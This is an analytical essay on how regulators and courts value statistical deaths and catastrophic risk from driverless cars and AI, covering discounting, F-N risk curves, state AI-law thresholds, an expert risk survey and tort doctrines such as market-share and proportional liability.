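The sums in the turbine rule are small, but Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) notes that the policy could also affect decisions about coal plants and oil refineries. EPA has since moved to repeal standards for cars and power plants. In *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, November 2026), Fann, Mork and Hubbell estimate that the resulting air pollution will add about $780 billion to the benefits lost through those repeals.

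### People spared by driverless cars

Safer driving, like cleaner air, has statistical beneficiaries. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles. If each crash would have caused one injury, and the average injury is 1% as bad as a death (an invented figure), avoiding them is worth as much as preventing about 8.4 deaths. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL), that is about $119 million.

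The estimate of 841 is Waymo's own, and it depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its taxis with. Driverless taxis operate only in certain cities, and human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, so a fair comparison has to correct for both.

The mileage is also too small to settle whether the cars prevent deaths. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if driverless cars had none over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 270 million, or 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is barely below the human average, which also includes fast rural roads where driverless taxis seldom go.

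Public debate about driverless cars concentrates on the people they hurt. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. The car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Cruise's conduct after the crash also contributed to this, since the state accused it of misrepresenting what had happened.

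When a driverless car injures someone, reporters can describe the injuries and investigators can reconstruct what the car did. Someone whom a driverless car avoids has no injury to show, and usually doesn't know that a human driver would have hit them. A campaign on behalf of the people spared would therefore have to rely on a statistic, while opponents of the cars can point to a victim.

There are good reasons to study the named victim's case closely. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one crash can reveal a flaw that thousands of them share. The victim may also be someone a human driver would have avoided hitting. Even if driverless cars prevent ten deaths and cause one, the victim's family can reasonably ask whether the company could have prevented that death as well. But if a regulator responds by taking all the cars off the road, about ten other people will die, and their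 families will have no reason to blame the regulator.

### Whether anyone prices AI rules

Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, is the US government's main guide to cost-benefit analysis. The office revised it in November 2023, and the draft of that revision contained the first changes proposed since 2003 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). An executive order (White House, 2025) then directed the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft, writes that research had advanced enough by then to justify a substantial update.

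The change makes future deaths cheaper. Analysts discount future benefits, meaning that they count a benefit for less the later it arrives. EPA's 2024 analysis used a rate of 2% a year, while its 2026 analysis used the 3% and 7% associated with the 2003 circular. For a $12.8 million death prevented 30 years from now, the present value is:

- $7.1 million at 2%
- $5.3 million at 3%
- $1.7 million at 7%

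The discount rate matters little when valuing deaths that a chatbot causes this year, but a great deal when valuing a safeguard against AI systems that may become dangerous decades from now.

Executive Order 12866, which requires federal agencies to weigh costs against benefits, is still in effect, as The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) points out. But in practice, the administration has largely replaced that test with a comparison of costs and cost savings, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. The turbine rule passes this new test because it saves companies money.

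These requirements apply to federal agencies' regulations, but many of the main American rules on advanced AI are state laws. Legislators in California and New York did not have to estimate how many deaths their reporting duties would prevent or put a value on those deaths. The European Commission declined to put a monetary value on the fundamental rights that its AI Act protects. The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 assessment of its rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments and automated decisions is a partial exception. It priced the cybercrime the rules would avert but not the harm from wrong or biased algorithmic decisions.

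A regulator could use the VSL for AI even without a reliable death toll by working backward from the cost, a method known as break-even analysis. Suppose a safeguard for the invented chatbot would cost $2 per user, or $200 million a year:

$200 million ÷ $11.7 million per death = about 17 deaths

The safeguard is worth its cost if it prevents at least 17 deaths a year, even if it has no other benefit. The regulator therefore needs to know whether the safeguard would prevent that many deaths, but not whether the chatbot causes 80 deaths a year or 120. If experts can't agree on whether it would, the next study has to estimate how many deaths the safeguard would prevent.

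## Small probabilities of catastrophe

A steady toll and a rare disaster can have the same expected harm. Suppose one technology gives each of a million people an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, so it kills 100 of them annually, give or take 20. Another has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing all million at once, so there is a 99% chance that it kills no one in a century.

Risk analysts distinguish individual risk, which is one person's yearly probability of death, from societal risk, which concerns the probability of an event that kills many people (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). The two technologies have equal individual risk but very different societal risk.

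A regulator can learn from separate deaths if it can recognize them. After one year it knows the death rate to within about 20%, and it can then introduce a safeguard and see whether the rate falls. If the deaths would all happen in one catastrophe, ten years of watching will almost certainly show nothing, and a regulator that waits for the first case will wait until a million people have died. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly probability above about one in four.

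For AI, nobody has even a full list of the events whose probabilities are missing. By contrast, doctors may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past events will miss the last two groups.

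A count of expected deaths also leaves out differences in recovery. When 100 people in a million die separately, the survivors can raise the victims' children and take over their jobs. When everyone in a region dies, help has to come from outside, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to help and no later generations.

### Curves for dams and nuclear plants

Engineers who assess dams and nuclear plants use a frequency-severity curve, or F-N curve, to show how often accidents of different sizes are likely to happen. The curve's height at n is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, these charts are the most widely used criteria for societal risk where authorities explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams. The American regulator of hydropower dams, FERC (2020), includes one in its guidelines,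 and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) lists the method among those that AI developers could borrow.

Suppose a dam can fail in two ways. A partial failure would kill 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. A total failure would kill 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. The curve then stands at 0.0011 up to 10 deaths, because both failures kill at least that many, and at 0.0001 from 11 to 100 deaths. The area under it is

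(10 × 0.0011) + (90 × 0.0001) = 0.02

This equals the expected number of deaths per year, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* shows for a similar case.

A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and require the curve to stay below it:

F(n) ≤ C ÷ n^α

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α, the slope, determines how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as accidents get larger. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if the slope is 1, and 100 times as rare if it is 2. Dutch authorities have used a slope of 2 for industrial sites, with C at 1 in 1,000 per year, according to the textbook chapter *Flood risk evaluation*.

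The table applies both slopes, with the Dutch value of C, to two invented plants that can each have only one kind of accident.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an accident | 10 | 1,000 |
| Yearly probability | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Limit without extra weight (slope 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Limit with extra weight (slope 2) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

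Both plants pass easily when large accidents get no extra weight. With the extra weight, plant A still passes, but an accident at plant B is 50 times as likely as the test allows.

Whether the extra weight is rational is open to dispute. Lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe the view that one event with 100 deaths is worse than 100 events with one death each, and raise the possibility that the extra weight stands in for the event's indirect consequences. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town, which is a good reason to count it as worse than its deaths alone. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. A regulator that gives extra weight to large accidents will sometimes have to accept more deaths overall to avoid them.

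Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A line with a slope of 1 and the same C illustrates the problem. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people with a yearly probability of 1.1 in 100,000 fails, because it is 10% over the limit at 100 deaths. A plant whose curve follows the line exactly from 1 to 100 deaths passes, although its expected deaths are nearly five times as high.

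Evans and Verlander would instead minimize expected disutility. This means assigning a badness to each size of accident and then averaging. Large accidents can still be given extra weight. If the badness of an accident rises with n^1.5 instead of n, plant B's risk is ten times as bad as plant A's. Expected disutility can also be compared with the cost of making either plant safer, which isn't possible with a pass or a fail.

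*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* uses aversion to large losses to set a minimum standard. An American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark is about 2 in 100 million, and most people ignore it. If an experiment had that chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 160. The paper argues that anyone who would forbid an experiment certain to kill 160 people should find this one at least as unacceptable.

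All these methods depend on how often the largest accidents happen, which is the hardest frequency to estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) examined the losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. Among the larger losses, those ten times as big were still about a fifth as common. Each tenfold step up in size therefore added about twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, so the average depends mostly on accidents too rare to appear in the record. If AI catastrophes follow a similar pattern, decades of data on minor incidents will be of little use for estimating the average harm.

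### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California and New York now define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

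New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended text published by the New York State Senate replaced this with California's figures. California had similarly changed its own threshold, which was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York also specifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash would not qualify.

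These definitions set a threshold for severity but not for probability, so neither law specifies whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 51 people is "material." Neither has a higher category, so 51 serious injuries and the end of humanity belong to the same class. Large developers must define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them and follow them. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

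Older industries also set numerical limits on probability. American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). The paper proposes that developers of high-risk AI should likewise have to prove their systems safe. Nuclear engineers can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

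### How companies set thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that choosing one kind of criterion over another can reflect an ethical view. AI companies have mostly written capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording three companies used in the spring of 2026.

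For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" level applied when a model could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on whether the model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy had discussed them but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

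In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's written policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require any precautions on this ground. Anthropic may still have taken some.

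Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds, and for deliberate misuse they take expected harm as the basic quantity. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this once with the AI model and once without it, and count only the difference. The result depends on who has access to the model, because a model that anyone can use will assist more criminals than one that only its developer can use.

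Public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion a year to the roughly $500 billion in damage that cybercrime would cause without AI. To keep the increase below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. Most of the inputs are the authors' own guesses, as they acknowledge, and the estimate leaves out the ways AI helps defenders.

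About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, where no single incident would be catastrophic. Under an expected-harm threshold, a model can therefore count as intolerable because of millions of small losses. The two state laws require a single incident, so they would not count these crimes together. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

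Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a quantitative threshold for biological weapons. Most tests of AI models measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for how much AI helps with formulation and delivery. This gap matters because an attacker has to get through six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI raises the chance of planning an attack properly from 20% to 80%, but an untrained attacker still has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of stabilizing and concentrating the agent, the overall probability quadruples but remains very small.

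This makes a regulator's job harder, since the risk with perhaps the worst outcome is the one without a numerical estimate. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend margins of safety for such cases and prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

### A survey of 272 experts

Where there is no record, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 areas of AI risk. In each area, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

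The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

If companies and governments carry on as before, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm is at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. If both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate stays above 10% in five areas and above 5% in all 24.

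| Area of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are high by the standards of nuclear safety. A reactor that only just met the American limit for core damage would have a 0.05% chance of it in five years, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone.

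But the survey's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the usual meaning of the word. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a civilization-scale intangible harm, such as worldwide democratic collapse. At $11.7 million per statistical death, a million deaths correspond to $11.7 trillion, or 117 times the financial threshold. By the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, cybercrime already costs about five times that threshold every year. An expert could therefore expect a financial "catastrophe" from cyberattacks without expecting anyone to die.

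The sample is another weakness. Of 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track, 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Experts rated only the areas they knew, so the number of raters per area ranged from 34 to 163, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own specialty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges these problems. It adds that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and that experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event that kills 800 million people.

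An average can also hide large disagreements. If nine experts out of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 10.8%, a figure that none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that the panel disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the areas overlap, and the researchers didn't ask about the combined probability.

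The survey is good evidence that many specialists consider catastrophe a serious possibility, but it does little to show that the chance of a million deaths in any one area is 10% rather than 1%.

### What catastrophe prevention is worth

Even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify spending a lot to prevent it, under the usual method of valuing safety. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, and separately the economist Charles Jones, have argued that ordinary valuations of life justify large spending against catastrophe, without any special concern for future generations.

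The arithmetic is short. Suppose a program would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. For 340 million Americans, that prevents 340,000 expected deaths. At the VSL of $11.7 million:

340,000 × $11.7 million = about $4 trillion

That is $11,700 per person, and it leaves out everyone in other countries. A $400 billion program would be worth its price to Americans if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

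The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk. Economists can estimate how many lives a guardrail saves, but nobody has measured how much a given safety program lowers the probability of extinction, so spending $400 billion on one might prevent no deaths. Saeri and colleagues asked how much practical efforts would help, but not what those efforts would be or what they would cost. The VSL also applies only to small changes in risk. Under the same formula, each American would pay $117,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than most of them earn in a year.

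Someone who distrusts the probabilities altogether might appeal to precaution instead. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where only the possible outcomes are known. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein allows precaution under uncertainty, and Carpenter and colleagues cite his argument that regulators must take such uncertainty into account. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), arguing that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, because a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm would be irreversible.

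The legal scholar John McGinnis, by contrast, rejects existential risk as a ground for regulating AI. Any precautionary rule faces the difficulty that restrictions can themselves have catastrophic consequences. A country that holds back its developers might leave the most powerful systems to a less careful rival, or delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. If the probabilities of these outcomes are also unknown, a rule to avoid the worst outcome forbids both regulating and not regulating. Precaution is more helpful when the measure, such as requiring tests before release, imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

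Emma Curran and other philosophers argue that contractualists should give catastrophe prevention a lower priority than its expected benefits suggest. Suppose a program lowers the risk that all eight billion people die by 0.1 percentage points, while the same money would save one person from certain death. On the ex ante view, each of the eight billion has a complaint only one-thousandth as strong as that person's. The ex post view gives the same result if it discounts each complaint by the chance that anyone will die. On both views, we should then save the one person rather than eight million expected lives.

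Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory or, like Frick, to supplement it. Francis's version of partial aggregation avoids the problem because all eight billion people are at risk of death, so every claim counts. Contractualism also doesn't always rank preventing a catastrophe last. If the alternative is a health program that lowers each child's risk of death by 1 in 2,000, the claims against the catastrophe are twice as strong, so even a strict ex ante contractualist would put them first.

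### People harmed now

Some critics think that speculation about catastrophes distracts from the people AI already harms. Raman and colleagues warn of "over-indexing on specialized thresholds at the expense of tackling current AI hazards," and say that such thresholds leave out risks such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* accuses promoters of AI of using the language of safety for "unverifiable or speculative risk thresholds," and so "only displaying a veneer of safety" while established safety standards weaken.

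The operator of the invented chatbot could pass every test for biological weapons, publish the results and comply with California's law while about 100 users a year died from the chatbot's advice. No threshold would cover those deaths, although one would cover possible deaths from an engineered pandemic.

Druzin and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that existing rules deal "piecemeal" with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and ignore extinction. Each complaint can be true of a different law. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for systems used in hiring and medicine, while SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes. SB 53 leaves out the chatbot's 100 deaths, but California's legislators might not have dealt with them even if they had never heard of catastrophic risk.

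Raman and colleagues respond to their own warning by adding discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption to the list of intolerable risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. This is sensible where the same measure serves both groups of victims. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's records can look for dangerous medical advice as well as for help with weapons. But a safety team that spends a month on one problem can't spend that month on the other, so the operator still has to choose between them.

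The word "speculative" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a harm is improbable or that nobody has measured its probability. The lack of a measurement is no reason to assume that the harm is unlikely. Most of the people who would be victims of a catastrophe in the next few years are alive today. They are statistical victims, much like next year's victims of the Southaven turbines, although the evidence for their deaths is far weaker.

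### When an invented number decides everything

The critics are on firmer ground when the probability is tiny and nobody can say where it came from. Suppose the operator of the chatbot can either fix the flaw that kills 100 users a year or guard against a remote scenario in which the software contributes to human extinction. Someone puts the chance of that scenario at one in a million per year:

8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

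If the chance of the remote scenario is one in a million a year, it appears to be 80 times as important as the flaw. If the chance is one in a billion, it comes to 8 expected deaths a year and the flaw takes priority. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities, so whoever chooses the probability decides which harm comes first. Counting future generations makes this worse, because if extinction would also prevent a million billion future lives, even a chance of one in a trillion comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year.

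The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, writes that "even a small probability of existential catastrophe could be highly practically significant." This is right if there is some support for the probability. If there is none, a critic can invent an equally small chance that the safeguard itself leads to extinction, and the two cancel out. Arguments that put the risk at 1%, for example, don't have this problem. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the case for action doesn't depend on multiplying an extremely small probability by an enormous loss.

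One proposed safeguard is to ignore any probability below a fixed level. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* notes that limit lines for dams and floods can include such a cut-off. But a risk above the cut-off can be divided into parts that each fall below it. If the cut-off is one in a million and 50 companies each create a risk of one in two million, each can ignore its own share, although together they create a risk of about one in 40,000. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the total risk from all sources.

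Carpenter and colleagues propose a process in which one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters would independently assign probabilities and losses to them. American insurers already estimate losses for terrorism scenarios. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

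The separation helps because people who have just written a vivid story may overestimate its probability. The detail also helps, because it breaks one invented number into steps that others can question. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the probability is 1 in 100,000. A critic can then argue that the third step is nearly impossible, or that the catastrophe could happen without it.

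Underwriters' estimates would still be guesses, because they have no record of such events either, and an insurer has little reason to price extinction carefully when nobody would be left to make a claim. The operator could ask for a range instead of a single figure and check whether the decision changes between its two ends. If the range runs from one in a billion to one in a million, the expected deaths run from 8 to 8,000, and the operator still can't tell from the estimate whether to fix the flaw first.

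## How law treats harm spread over many people

Someone who sues for compensation usually has to show that they were injured themselves, prove that the defendant caused the injury, and stand to recover more than the case costs. A family with a saved conversation in which the invented chatbot recommended a fatal dose might meet all three conditions. The chatbot's other victims would have more trouble because nobody knows who they are. Judges and legislators have made some exceptions for such people, and they sometimes let a public authority act when no individual can.

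### Standing without a named victim

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an "injury in fact" that is concrete, personal and "actual or imminent," that the defendant caused, and that a court can remedy. An organization can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone.

The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a statistical injury in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected to a rule that let companies go on producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. EPA put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000, while an industry group put it at 1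 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members:

500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 cancers

500,000 ÷ 129,000 = 3.9 cancers

The judges inferred that two to four members would develop cancer and let NRDC sue, although nobody could say which members.

The judges had dismissed the case earlier that year because the annual risk looked trivial, but they changed their minds after EPA's own expert told them that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. Spread over 75 years, a risk of 1 in 129,000 is only about 1 in 10 million a year, so the choice of period may have decided whether NRDC could sue. NRDC still lost, because the court held that the international decisions NRDC relied on were not enforceable law.

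Three years later, the Supreme Court took a stricter view. According to *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Gillman, Graber and Whittington's edited text of the judgment, the Forest Service had exempted small projects after forest fires from its usual public consultation. Environmental groups challenged the exemption and one timber sale in the Sequoia National Forest. After the parties settled the dispute over that sale, the groups could no longer identify a particular member whom the exemption threatened.

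Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Summers v. Earth Island Institute* reports that the Court ruled 5–4 that a specific member must face an actual and imminent injury for the group to sue. Justice Stephen Breyer, who disagreed, thought that groups with so many members had shown a "realistic likelihood" that some of them would be affected. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called this "a hitherto unheard-of test for organizational standing," according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work.

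The two rulings can be partly reconciled by looking at who was at risk. A timber sale affects only the people who use that piece of forest, whereas ozone loss raises everyone's risk of cancer. Scalia's opinion in *Summers* left an exception for activities that affect all of an organization's members. After that ruling, inferring that two to four unnamed members will fall ill (an ex post argument) is probably not enough, but a named member might still be able to sue over their own 1-in-129,000 risk (an ex ante argument). Mank (2011) discusses what *Summers* means for the NRDC decision and has argued for a more generous test that would require only a "realistic threat" of harm.

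It is also unclear how large each person's risk must be. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2008), a consumer group argued that a federal standard for tire-pressure warnings was too weak. It estimated that, compared with a stricter standard, this one raised its members' yearly risk of death by 0.21 to 1.2 in a million. The hypothetical chatbot's one-in-a-million risk falls within that range.

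The court held that the challenged rule must substantially raise a person's risk, and that the total risk that results must also be substantial. It never decided whether the claimed risk was large enough, because it found the statistics unreliable. Public Citizen's statistician had included recalled tires, whose failures often had nothing to do with pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which the stricter standard would give an earlier warning, but ignored the 39% in which the warning would come later.

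The judges worried that "virtually any citizen" could otherwise challenge a safety rule by pointing to a slightly safer alternative. Every safety rule leaves some risk, and elected officials are better placed than judges to decide how much is worth removing. This is a strong argument against letting courts rewrite the tire standard, but a weaker one when a person sues a company over a risk no agency has examined. Federal courts still require an injury in fact in both situations.

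### A risk that never came true

The U.S. Supreme Court considered damages for a risk of harm in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared only first and last names when it marked 8,185 people in its files as potential matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, had trouble buying a car after the dealer saw the alert.

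During the period at issue, TransUnion sent outside businesses reports containing these alerts on only 1,853 people. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no potential creditor received it. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Court held that only the 1,853 could recover damages for the alerts. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented with three colleagues, arguing that people had historically been able to sue over the violation of a private legal right alone.

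The majority still allowed some claims based on risk. If a risk is imminent and substantial, a court can order the defendant to stop before anyone gets hurt, according to the summary that the law firm Severson reproduces. To recover damages, people must show more, such as that the risk came true or that exposure to it did separate harm. The 6,332 people had shown neither. They could not rely on the others in the class, because every member needs standing to recover damages (Inside Class Actions, *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing*, 2021).

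This rule makes sense in TransUnion's case. The company sent out alerts for about 23% of the class, so paying those people in full covers the harm the alerts did to people's reputations. It owes the others nothing for a harm they didn't suffer. But this works only because TransUnion's records show whose reports it sent. Nobody has an equivalent list of the people who died because of the hypothetical chatbot, so their families can't show that it caused the deaths. Its surviving users can't collect damages either, because the risk didn't come true for them.

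### How 100 deaths can produce no compensation

Civil courts normally require a plaintiff to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose again that all of the invented chatbot's 100 deaths occur among the 150,000 users it has flagged as suicidal, and that 300 of these users would have died that year anyway. The attributable fraction is

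100 ÷ 400 = 25%

Each of the 400 families can therefore show a 25% chance that the chatbot caused the death. If they have no other evidence, all 400 lose and the operator pays nothing, even if everyone in court accepts that the chatbot caused 100 of the deaths.

If the chatbot causes 400 deaths instead of 100, the total rises to 700, and the probability that it caused any given death rises to 57%. If courts accept statistics alone as proof, all 700 families recover full damages, and the operator pays for 300 deaths it didn't cause. At $4 million per death (an invented figure), it pays $2.8 billion for $1.6 billion of harm. The ordinary rule thus gives a company too little reason to reduce small risks and can make it overpay for large ones.

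Saved conversations can change the result. Suppose they show that the chatbot had encouraged the user to die in 120 of the 400 cases, and that it caused 90 of those deaths but only 10 of the other 280. The probability that the chatbot caused a given death is then 75% for the 120 families and under 4% for the rest. The 120 families win, and the operator pays $480 million, which is close to the $400 million of harm it caused. Whether the ordinary rule works therefore depends on how well the evidence distinguishes one death from another, and the operator holds most of that evidence.

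Courts have relaxed the rule in a few situations. Judith Sindell developed tumors that she traced to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug using the same formula, and decades later she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took.

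Market-share liability addresses doubt about which company caused the harm, so it doesn't help families who can't show that any chatbot was responsible. It also works best for identical products, because a company with 10% of the market then causes about 10% of the injuries. Two chatbots can give very different answers to the same suicidal user, so the more popular one may well be less dangerous.

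Another exception treats the loss of a chance as an injury. In a Washington case from 1983, *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a late diagnosis had cut a lung cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so his family would have lost under the ordinary rule. The state's supreme court let the case go to a jury. In states that adopt the idea, a common method is to multiply the damages for a death by the lost chance:

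14% × $4 million = $560,000

A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning can reduce the person's chances in the same way. But American courts have mostly confined the loss-of-chance doctrine to medical malpractice, where a doctor has taken responsibility for improving the patient's chances. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the doctrine even for medical malpractice in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). To sue, the family would also have to know that the chatbot gave bad advice.

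Some scholars would go further and make companies pay in proportion to risk. The American law professor David Rosenberg argued in 1984 that courts should do this when a product exposes large numbers of people to a disease that also has other causes. In the chatbot case, each of the 400 families would receive 25% of its damages:

| Rule | Families who receive money | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
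| More likely than not, with statistics only | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Liability in proportion to risk | 400 | $1 million | $400 million |
| Full payment with perfect knowledge | 100 | $4 million | $400 million |

Proportional liability makes the operator pay for exactly the harm it did, which gives it the right incentive to fix the chatbot. But it distributes the money badly, because the 100 families whose relatives died because of the chatbot get a quarter of what they lost, while 300 other families receive $1 million each for deaths the chatbot didn't cause. Someone who thinks a lawsuit exists to correct a wrong between two people will object to both results, though someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths can reply that the ordinary rule gives the 100 families nothing.

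Britain has tried a version of this. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer that had exposed a worker to asbestos should pay only for its share of the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, so that a victim could collect full compensation from any one of the employers. Proportional payment had left victims with only part of their compensation when some of their former employers no longer existed.

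A court could also charge the operator for the risk before anyone dies. At $4 million per death, a one-in-a-million risk comes to $4 per user, or $400 million in total. Few users would sue for $4, and after *TransUnion* a federal court would probably not award it.

Catastrophes need a different approach, because a company that causes one may be unable to pay. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting juries award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. Juries would have to guess the probability of the larger disaster. American constitutional law also limits how far punitive damages may exceed the actual loss, so legislators would probably have to act before such awards could reflect a risk to millions of people.

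The European Union has lowered, but not removed, the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. This helps people who can't inspect an AI model, but a claimant who could show only a 25% probability that the defect caused the damage would probably not meet that standard.

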